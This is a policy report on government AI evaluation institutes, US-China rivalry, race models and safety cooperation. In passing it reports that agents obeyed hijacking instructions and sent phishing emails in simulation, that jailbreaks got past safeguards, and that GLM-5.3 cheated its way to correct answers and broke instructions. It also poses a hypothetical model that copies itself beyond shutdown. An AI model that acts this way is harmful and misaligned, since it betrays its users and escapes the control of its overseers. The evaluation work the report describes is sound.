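UK AISI has published its simulated networks, research on test methods and a detailed test of a named American model. CAISI has mostly published evaluations of Chinese models and guidance for other evaluators. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but it was still publishing some of its work. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 in September, and on 24 November NIST asked for comments on draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating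 SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means how much better people do at a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with a model's help than without it.

Where both institutes have tested the same model, they have largely agreed. UK AISI separately found GLM-5.2 about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, which matches CAISI's overall estimate of its cyber ability. This agreement is reassuring evidence of competence but weaker evidence of impartiality, since Britain is a close American ally. CAISI also runs many of its tests on Inspect, software that UK AISI developed, so an error in Inspect could mislead both institutes.

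### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's best-known evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model did better on almost every benchmark, and one American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

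In its security tests, CAISI placed malicious instructions where an AI agent would come across them while working, an attack known as hijacking. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on American frontier models. In simulation, some sent phishing emails or stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

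Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the results to promote American products, announcing that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, replied in October 2025 that the report was a political attack that presented the ordinary weaknesses of open models as a security threat without showing any backdoor or spying. He had good reason to complain about the tone, but an AI assistant that obeys instructions hidden in an email is a serious problem for the company using it, even if nobody put a backdoor in the model.

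The evaluation also mixed two ideas of what a good result is. It counted DeepSeek's weakness at cyber tasks as a shortcoming because it made the models less useful. A year later, American evaluators treated GLM-5.3's strength at similar tasks as a danger. Both views are reasonable, but an evaluator who can choose between them after seeing the score can criticise a foreign model whether its score is high or low.

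### CAISI's later evaluations of Chinese models

In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model that was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives a "CCP alignment score", the average share of the party's talking points that a model's answers supported. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, and its censorship was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. A single average across languages would not have shown readers that Spanish-speaking users would encounter little censorship.

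The May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI got this figure with a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

CAISI then converts ability into points, so that each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times higher. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

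The method is sound, but the result depends on the choice of tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* notes that DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks put V4 Pro only about two months behind. Three of CAISI's nine benchmarks produced most of the difference. V4 Pro was 33 to 39 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on hacking challenges, abstract reasoning and PortBench, a secret CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. On the other six, it was never more than 7 points behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked those three after seeing the results. But it weighted five subjects equally, and someone who cared mainly about mathematics would have found a much smaller gap.

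CAISI has published results that favour Chinese companies too. V4 Pro cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. GLM-5.2 withstood all 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried and refused most openly malicious cyber requests, though it still helped build attacks when the request did not sound malicious. Both evaluations also left out political narratives. An evaluator determined to make Chinese models look bad would probably not have published evaluations like these.

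CAISI's choice of models to evaluate is less balanced. NIST's list of CAISI's publications since mid-2025 includes evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, but no similar evaluation of an American model. American models appear mainly as comparisons. The AI Action Plan includes an instruction for CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, but no matching instruction for American ones.

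CAISI also looks for flaws in American models, but it handles them differently. In 2025 it found a way for an attacker to take control of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, before either organization announced them. Fixing flaws before announcing them is normal practice in computer security and protects users. But it also means the public is more likely to hear about a flaw in an American model after the company has fixed it, in an announcement about successful cooperation.

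CAISI may also become less independent. The White House planned to bring in three senior CAISI officials from the Commerce Department to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, but it would make it harder for foreign governments to believe that politics had not influenced CAISI's results.

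### What another laboratory could reproduce

| CAISI's finding | Could another laboratory check it? | Which choices affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese open model's ExploitBench score | Yes, the test and the model are both public | How many attempts to allow, and with what tools |
| Its PortBench score | Only if CAISI shares the secret tasks | Which programming skills to test |
| How often it obeys malicious requests | Yes, with the same requests and jailbreaks | What a model should refuse, and whether to count a rival's filters |
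| How many months it is behind | Mostly, but some of the tasks are secret | How much weight to give each subject |
| How often it repeats party narratives | Yes, with the same questions and scoring rules | Which government's claims to look for |

CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment compared the safeguards of American and Chinese models under different conditions. CAISI tested the American models with their filters on, as the public gets them. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding filters, as a company that downloads them might. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own online service might have produced different results. The comparison is fair for a hospital choosing between a downloaded Chinese model and an American subscription. But it does not show that Chinese engineers are worse at training a model to refuse, because part of the American models' advantage may come from their filters.

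Tests for political narratives depend even more on the evaluator's values. Another laboratory could reproduce CAISI's count, but CAISI chose to count Chinese claims. A Chinese evaluator could count how often American models repeat the US government's positions and publish an equally reproducible score. CAISI at least reported the political results separately, whereas one Chinese benchmark includes "sensitive politics" in its safety rating.

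### GLM-5.3 and the value of a second test

GLM-5.3 is a good test of whether evaluators with different interests can agree. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks, giving access only to selected security partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding known security flaws, a result that a developer has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

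Z.ai, a Chinese company, reported that its model scored about 8.7 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, and American and Japanese evaluators got similar results. CAISI, the American agency, got about 9.8, but it gave the model three tries at each task and counted the best one. Japan's institute gave it one try and got 8.34. This agreement gives other countries a better reason to believe the results than any single institute's reputation could.

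The Japanese institute nearly underestimated GLM-5.3 badly. In its first run the model scored only 0.61, well below the older GLM-5.2, although reports had suggested that the new model was better at building attacks. The evaluators found from the records that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the tool for grading its work. They changed three settings that controlled how the test passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it. The score rose to 8.34, but they could not tell which change had mattered most.

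An evaluator can therefore be biased without falsifying anything. If it investigates only the results that surprise it, it will correct mistakes that contradict its expectations and keep those that confirm them. An American evaluator that expected a Chinese model to be weak might have accepted 0.61. CAISI guards against this by first reproducing some of the developer's published scores. This check would probably have exposed a fault as large as the one in Japan.

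日本時事新聞 also reports that the institute was cautious about what the score means. The test ran V8 without the rest of the browser's defences, and it used flaws that were already public, so the model may have seen solutions during training. Even if several institutes agreed on a score, they could all overestimate the danger outside the laboratory.

Private evaluators have tested GLM-5.3 too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, while the same attacks failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they had a commercial interest in this result. Pogorelec reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) that Irregular, a security company, found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks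 and that it broke instructions in separate tests. Because the model's weights are public, sceptics can check both companies' work.

### The International Network's joint tests

The International Network is the main attempt to make such comparisons routine. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. They dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after the British and American institutes had dropped it from theirs. The new name suits the Network's work, since its members compare ways of measuring models and do not decide how much risk is acceptable.

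In the first joint exercise, in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. They chose easy public benchmarks to find out whether they would get the same results. On school mathematics problems, the model first scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in the UK's and 96.4 in the United States'. The three institutes shared their code and traced the differences to how their software read the answers and how long it let the model reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

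Teams from three countries gave the same model a reading test that included questions with no answer. The United States got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3, because the American team had spent longer improving its instructions and let the model reason step by step. None of these scores is wrong, since the American one is closer to what the model can do with expert help and the British one to what an ordinary user might get. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* recommends recording such choices, and suggests that institutes could settle their methods before testing and agree on how to report negative results. If one institute tested models from two countries, it could create a gap of 9 points just by working harder on one of them.

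Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise, published in 2025, on whether models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as participants. The exercise tested models in conversation in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. On some tasks the models behaved safely about 99 per cent of the time.

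Agents did much worse in the third exercise, in July 2025, than in the second, though the comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different. Besides the cyber tests, nine members gave two unnamed models 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information in each of nine languages. The larger, closed model behaved safely on about 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open one on about 23 per cent. Overall, the models behaved slightly more safely in English, but this was not true of both.

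The third exercise also tested whether AI could do the grading. Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and people who spoke each language checked the same cases. One model disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The AI graders were usually too lenient, and in one case they considered it harmless to move money out of stolen accounts. In Mandarin, however, they were stricter than the human graders. The humans also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues therefore recommend that institutes agree on how to grade unclear cases before they start.

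The United States did not take part in the second or third exercise, but it strongly influenced the Network's consensus of February 2026, a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations. NIST calls the consensus preliminary and notes that it reflects much of CAISI's own work. NIST also promises that CAISI will use the Network to advocate for both American interests and "gold-standard measurement science", aims that could conflict, like those in CAISI's mandate.

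### Four remedies

Secret tests, which researchers call held-out tests, make an evaluator more competent but make its impartiality harder to check. CAISI runs Chinese models on its own servers but reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services, so unless contracts prevent it, the American companies could see test questions that the Chinese companies cannot. CAISI could address some of these concerns by letting an allied institute inspect its tests and by publishing each test once it becomes too easy for current models.

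Repeating a test in a second country catches faulty set-ups and exaggerated results. This works best when the second institute has different interests and uses its own software. It does not correct for a biased choice of models to test. The second institute also needs access to the model, so outsiders can check almost everything CAISI publishes about Chinese open-weight models but much less of what it publishes about closed American ones. If Washington wants other countries to trust American tests, it could ask American developers to give institutes in Japan or France the same access CAISI has.

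Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's tests as if they were its own. This would spare developers from repeating the same test in every market and let small countries use results they could not produce themselves. But it requires countries to trust each other already, and one evaluator's mistake can spread to every country that accepts its results. Aviation regulators elsewhere had long relied heavily on the American authorities to certify Boeing's aircraft. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the European regulator insisted on its own review and let the plane fly again about two months after the American regulator did.

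Chemical safety offers a better precedent. Since 1981, OECD members have accepted each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and allowed inspections. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. A similar agreement on AI would let France accept American measurements of a model's hacking skills and still set a stricter limit. It would need agreed test methods, which the Network has begun to write, and inspections of the institutes, which the Network does not carry out.

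Evaluators independent of governments would be harder for a minister to pressure. They could publish an unflattering result about an American model without considering trade policy. But most of them lack classified knowledge, and they have no legal power to demand access to a model. Many also depend on developers for money or access. Irregular, for example, has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. A public grant and a legal right of access would make such evaluators more independent of the companies, but the government that provided both could take them away. Funding from several governments would reduce this risk.

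## Whether rivalry makes safety rules weaker or stronger

A good test protects nobody if no government requires developers to take it. Rivalry could change what governments require in two opposite ways.

One prediction is what economists call a race to the bottom, in which each government loosens its rules so that its own developers do not fall behind. The United States might shorten its reviews of new models to protect its lead over China, and China might then drop some of its own checks, leaving both countries with weaker rules than either wanted.

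The opposite prediction is that rivalry makes rules stronger, because governments compete to have the most trusted ones. A hospital in Nairobi choosing between an American and a Chinese model may not be able to examine either properly, so it may prefer the one whose government checks models more carefully. Strict rules would then help a country export its models, as strict food inspection can help it sell beef.

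### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled the pessimistic prediction mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. They imagined several teams, which could be companies or countries, racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c − s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works well with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

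A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds the rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To win, the follower must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's level is *s*, the follower's payoff from winning is therefore just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as

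*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is lower.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5, for a payoff of almost 0.5, compared with 0.35 for letting the leader win. If enmity fell to 0.25, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.8, which would cut the chance of disaster to 20 per cent.

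In the model, doubling the lead would have the same effect as halving the enmity. This gives some support both to American officials who want to stay further ahead of China and to diplomats who want the two countries to fear each other less. But limits on chip exports to China may have opposing effects, because they may lengthen the American lead and also make each side more hostile to the other's success.

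Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the paper's formulas give a 75 per cent chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and about 83 per cent if both know both teams' capabilities. A published estimate that a Chinese model is a few months behind might therefore encourage both sides to take risks. However, Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

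### Adding a rule to the model

The model does not include governments, safety rules or shared tests. It also has no customers who prefer a safer product, so it could not produce the optimistic prediction. In the model, safety work only slows development, but in practice some of it, such as protecting AI agents against hijacking, improves the product.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to be safer than the race would otherwise allow, but they do not model such an agreement. One can be added to the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 by requiring one or both teams to meet a minimum safety level.

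| Minimum safety level | Who wins | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5, for the leader only | Follower | Just under 0.3 | About 70% |
| 0.7, for the leader only | Follower | Just under 0.5 | About 50% |
| 0.5, for both | Leader | Just under 0.7 | About 30% |

A mild rule that applies only to the leader does harm, because the follower overtakes the leader by being less careful. American opponents of regulation fear this outcome. A strict rule that applies only to the leader reduces the danger a little but makes the leader lose the race, so the leader has no reason to accept it. If the same mild rule applies to both teams, the danger halves and the leader still wins.

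These results depend on the rule slowing development. A test of a finished model delays its sale, but the developer can keep using the model for research in the meantime. The delay still costs the company revenue, but it probably affects the race less than interrupting training would.

### How much of a lead looser rules can buy

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. According to Abiri, this "Regulation Sacrifice" makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers down enough to matter, and winning the race adds more to a country's security than the missing safeguards take away.

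Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead comes mostly from Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On a common test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Yet the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and its AI companies attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. He explains that knowledge spreads through open models, published research, leaks and researchers who change jobs, while training keeps getting cheaper.

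The gap had not closed by 2026. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was about eight months behind. That fits Abiri's claim that leads last for months rather than years, but the American lead has lasted longer than his figures from early 2025 might have suggested.

He is less convincing on whether rules slow developers down. One of his examples is the US Food and Drug Administration, whose median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months in the decade after 2012, as Congress gave it more money and clearer procedures. A well-funded regulator can evidently work faster than a poorly funded one, but a drug company would still reach the market sooner without a review. The example is more useful as a warning about CAISI, whose small budget could cause long delays in reviews that are meant to be short.

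His evidence from China is mixed. Regulators held back ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, for about six months while they completed a security assessment. But once the paperwork was standardised, most of the leading Chinese models got through the process within weeks. The first company to face a new rule may therefore be delayed much longer than those that follow.

The best counterargument is that even a short lead could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself. Abiri attributes it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model. A country that is eight months ahead could use its models to speed up its research and extend its lead to a year, then two. Its rivals, meanwhile, could copy its safety discoveries without doing the research themselves. On this view, the narrowing gap of 2024 is weak evidence about the future, because the models of that time did little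 of the research that produced their successors.

Abiri replies that early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. This does not really answer the argument, since none of those technologies improves itself. He gives a better reply elsewhere in the article: if a country wins the race without good safeguards, others can steal or copy its system, and nobody may be able to recall a system that has escaped control. The race model supports him here, because a lead reduces the danger only if the leader uses some of it to take precautions. A government that expects a short lead to become decisive should care even more about how safe the winning system is.

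### The reasons officials gave

If rivalry loosens safety rules, officials will probably cite their rivals when they loosen them. But that wouldn't prove rivalry was the real reason, since "China will win" is a convenient argument for anyone who dislikes regulation. Other changes that came before each decision are therefore worth checking too.

| Case | Which way the rule moved | Did officials cite rivalry? | Other likely causes |
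|---|---|---|---|
| Trump revokes Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Looser | Yes, as American leadership | Campaign promise |
| Congress considers a ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | No change | Yes, with China named | Companies' wish for a single set of rules |
| Trump postpones the testing order, May 2026 | Looser | Yes, with China named | Lobbying by technology executives |
| Trump signs the order, June 2026 | Stricter | Yes, but mainly as a reason for light rules | Fear of cyberattacks, public opinion |
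| EU postpones its high-risk rules, July 2026 | Looser | Partly, as competitiveness | Late standards, lobbying |
| China softens its draft rules on generative AI, 2023 | Looser than the draft, stricter than before | Not openly | Support for industry |

#### Washington's case against regulation

American officials often cited rivalry in 2025. The White House called the requirements in President Biden's order "onerous" and a threat to the country's technological leadership. But *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) notes that Trump had already promised to undo Biden's AI rules. He would probably have revoked the order even without the rivalry.

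That spring, supporters of the ban on state AI laws warned that without it the United States would lose to China. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without "European-style regulations". The argument was evidently popular in Congress, and the House of Representatives passed the ban, but it did not become law. In December, Trump tried to override state laws by executive order. The law firm Lathrop GPM links that order to his June 2026 order on frontier models.

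#### The cancelled signing

The clearest case of an official citing China came on 21 May 2026, when the White House called off Trump's signing of the order on voluntary testing about three hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, and he said he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

Lobbying probably mattered at least as much. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, phoned the president that morning. He warned that voluntary reviews could turn into licensing and hand China the lead. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop AI models, made similar calls. Semafor adds that the lobbyists found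 allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

Sources also gave simpler explanations for the postponement. One told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives had been unable to attend.

American developers disagreed about the order, although they all compete with the same Chinese companies. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the testing plan, which suggests that not everyone in the industry expected the plan to help China. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want a settled procedure, because the White House was already stopping it from giving more companies access to Mythos. Kahn points out that the government had examined OpenAI's wider release of GPT-5.5 less closely, although that model was almost as capable.

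Trump signed the order 12 days later. The main change was to cut the government's period of early access from up to 90 days in the May draft to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) also reports that executives had pushed back before the White House narrowed the order.

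Rivalry with China was as strong on 2 June as on 21 May, so it cannot explain why Trump changed his mind. It may help explain why the final review was shorter. Even Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported testing and thought the order was worthwhile despite its drawbacks, called a 90-day wait "a real cost in a fast-moving race".

#### The turn to testing

Fear of cyberattacks did more than rivalry to make American policy stricter. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the AI model Mythos. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), an August news report, attributes the June order to concern about Mythos and calls the new system an about-face. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) also identifies cybersecurity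 as the main reason for CAISI's new testing agreements in May. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Many Republicans also supported testing. Days before the cancelled signing, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of the president urged him to make testing compulsory. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, 79 per cent wanted the government to test models before release. The group has an interest in that result, but the result is consistent with other polls in which most Republicans were worried about AI.

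Rivalry still influenced which rules Washington chose. In the Federal Register text of the order, the government promises to protect American technology from theft by adversaries and to strengthen the country's "global AI dominance". The export controls that followed in June specifically barred foreigners from Anthropic's models. Fear of foreign attackers can therefore lead a government to tighten its rules, but that is a different motive from wanting to win foreign customers' trust.

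The government's informal control then grew faster than the law. In July the administration began deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to two people cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The voluntary testing scheme was ready in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But in September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had reached no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

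By early December, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws, which many in Congress had wanted to ban the year before (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. None of the bills has become law, so a later president could still drop most of these checks.

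#### Europe and China

Europe's delay fits the pessimistic prediction better. In April 2025, the European Commission published an action plan to make Europe a global leader in AI and asked companies how it could lighten the AI Act's burden on small firms. British ministers delayed a broad AI bill partly because they feared that strict rules would drive away investment. The Commission and Britain were competing mainly for companies and money, with the United States as much as with anyone, rather than trying to beat China to a dangerous technology.

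But rivalry did not loosen the EU's safety duties for frontier models. The late technical standards also gave the EU a reason for delay unrelated to other countries. If the aim was to catch up, the delay may not help much. Anu Bradford, the scholar of the Brussels effect, blames Europe's technology gap mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

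China loosened its main rules for generative AI before they took effect. The 2023 draft would have required a licence for every service and held developers to an unrealistic standard of truthfulness. The final version dropped both requirements but kept the political content rules and security assessments for services that could influence public opinion. Abiri and other scholars think competition with the United States contributed to this change. They have to infer the motive, because Chinese officials do not debate such decisions in public. Since then China has kept and enforced its checks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

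China and the United States have moved closer together on testing before release. China began with broad controls and relaxed some of them, while the United States began with almost none and added a narrow scheme for cyber risks. In a simple race to the bottom, neither country would have added controls.

Domestic institutions may explain more of the remaining differences than rivalry does. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, analysed which words appear near each other in official AI documents from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was most closely associated with health in EU documents, robustness in American ones and stability in Chinese ones. The EU's texts focused on certifying products, and China's on controlling what AI services produce. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same word for different things.

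This makes it less likely that one government will loosen a rule just because another has. A European certificate for a medical device and a Chinese check on political content do not compete directly. But the study measures vocabulary, not the reasons for decisions, and its American documents include the Biden order that Trump revoked in January 2025.

### Whether buyers reward strict rules

Much less evidence supports the optimistic prediction. No government in these cases tightened a rule mainly to win foreign customers. The closest evidence comes from AI executives for whom rivalry is a reason to write rules before someone else does. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI want outside testing under American leadership, and Musk, who had lobbied against the May order, praised Hassabis's plan in July, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*.

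Abiri offers some evidence that investors like clear rules. Start-ups in a British scheme that let them test financial products under a regulator's supervision raised about 15 per cent more money. He also cites a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of market growth, but it covered digital assets, not AI. Clear rules also need not be strict, and an investor might be just as happy with a clear promise that the government will never block a model.

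Frazier and Rozenshtein argue more directly that a credible review could increase sales, because large companies and operators of critical infrastructure may hesitate to use the latest models if they cannot tell how risky they are. This is plausible for dangers that would harm the buyer. A bank that uses an AI agent will pay for evidence that the agent won't leak customers' details.

This argument is less plausible for the dangers that frontier tests are meant to find. If a model can help a stranger make a biological weapon, the bank still profits just as much from using it, and most victims of an attack would not be the model's buyers. The bank therefore has little reason to pay more for a model that refuses such requests. A government buyer has more reason to, because it would have to respond to the attack.

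## How far rivals can cooperate on safety while competing to lead

If a terrorist used AI to make a virus, the American and Chinese governments would both have to deal with the outbreak, whichever country's model the terrorist had used. That gives them a reason to work together on safety while they compete. But some safety work could also help a rival build better models or learn military secrets, so each government has to decide what it can safely share.

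### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give four criteria for that decision. A joint project is risky if it could:

- make AI more capable everywhere, as some safety techniques do
- help the rival catch up
- reveal other national secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid that researchers want to protect from AI attacks
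- give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software

They apply these criteria to four areas of research and judge that two, verification and shared protocols, are easier for rivals than the others.

| Area | What rivals would do together | Main risk | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Find ways to check a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model | A partner plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Easier |
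| Protocols | Write down good practice, such as how to report an incident | A partner pushes for wording that suits its own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Build shared software or computing centres | A partner uses them to build stronger models | Harder |
| Evaluations | Develop and run tests of what models can do | A partner learns secrets, or how to get more out of its own models | Harder |

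Verification ranks above evaluation as an area for cooperation because it mostly confirms what a country has already declared, whereas an evaluation can uncover abilities that nobody knew about. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each government knew in advance roughly how much the others would see.

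The ranking reflects experts' judgement. It leaves out the benefits of cooperation, so the easiest areas for cooperation may not be the most useful. It also concerns research, and scientists from two countries can design a way to measure a data centre's computing use without either country letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

Still, joint research can make inspection possible later. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed for years over how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a blast at its test site. The treaty came into force in 1990, with detailed rules for checking compliance.

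### A severity scale and a set of test questions

Suppose American and Chinese officials consider sharing a scale for the severity of AI incidents and a set of 200 test questions. On the scale, level 1 is a brief fault, and level 4 is a model that has copied itself to outside computers and that its developer cannot shut down. American weapons experts wrote the questions to test whether a model can help someone make a virus more contagious.

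| Risk | Sharing the severity scale | Sharing the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI everywhere | Almost none | Small, unless developers start training models to score well |
| Help for the rival | Almost none | The questions give it a way to measure progress towards a dangerous ability |
| Loss of secrets | Little, if the scale uses only public knowledge | The questions show which steps the experts consider difficult |
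| Harm by the partner | It may argue for wording that hides its own failures | It may leak the questions, or train its models to fail them and look safe |

The scale is the better place to start. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a common definition of an incident would let countries compare their records, even if each ran its own reporting system.

Using the scale would be harder than agreeing on it. If the United States reported a level 4 incident, China would learn that an American company had a model capable of causing one, perhaps a model the company had not announced. A government might be tempted to report the incident as a level 2 instead. The two countries would therefore also need to agree on what evidence goes with a report and how soon it must arrive.

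The United States and China could get some of the benefit of shared tests without exchanging the questions. Each could write its own secret questions to a common plan, with the same subjects and similar difficulty, and run them on an open-weight model that both can download. If the model appeared dangerous on the American test but harmless on the Chinese one, experts could look for the reason. For cyberattacks, the two countries could start with public tests such as ExploitBench, on which American, Japanese and Chinese testers have already got similar results for GLM-5.3.

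### From Geneva to Lima

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from the American think tank Asia Society, the American side was led by officials from the National Security Council and the State Department's office for emerging technology. The Chinese side was led by officials from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Neither delegation's leaders came from a body that tests frontier models. The talks did not continue after President Trump took office in January 2025.

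On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say the presidents also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, but the White House's account of the meeting was narrower. A country could honour the statement and still use AI in the warning systems that inform a president.

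The statement met all four criteria for low risk. It required no tests, revealed no secrets and restricted nothing that either government is known to have planned. For the same reasons, it did little to change how either country develops AI.

### The agreement of September 2026

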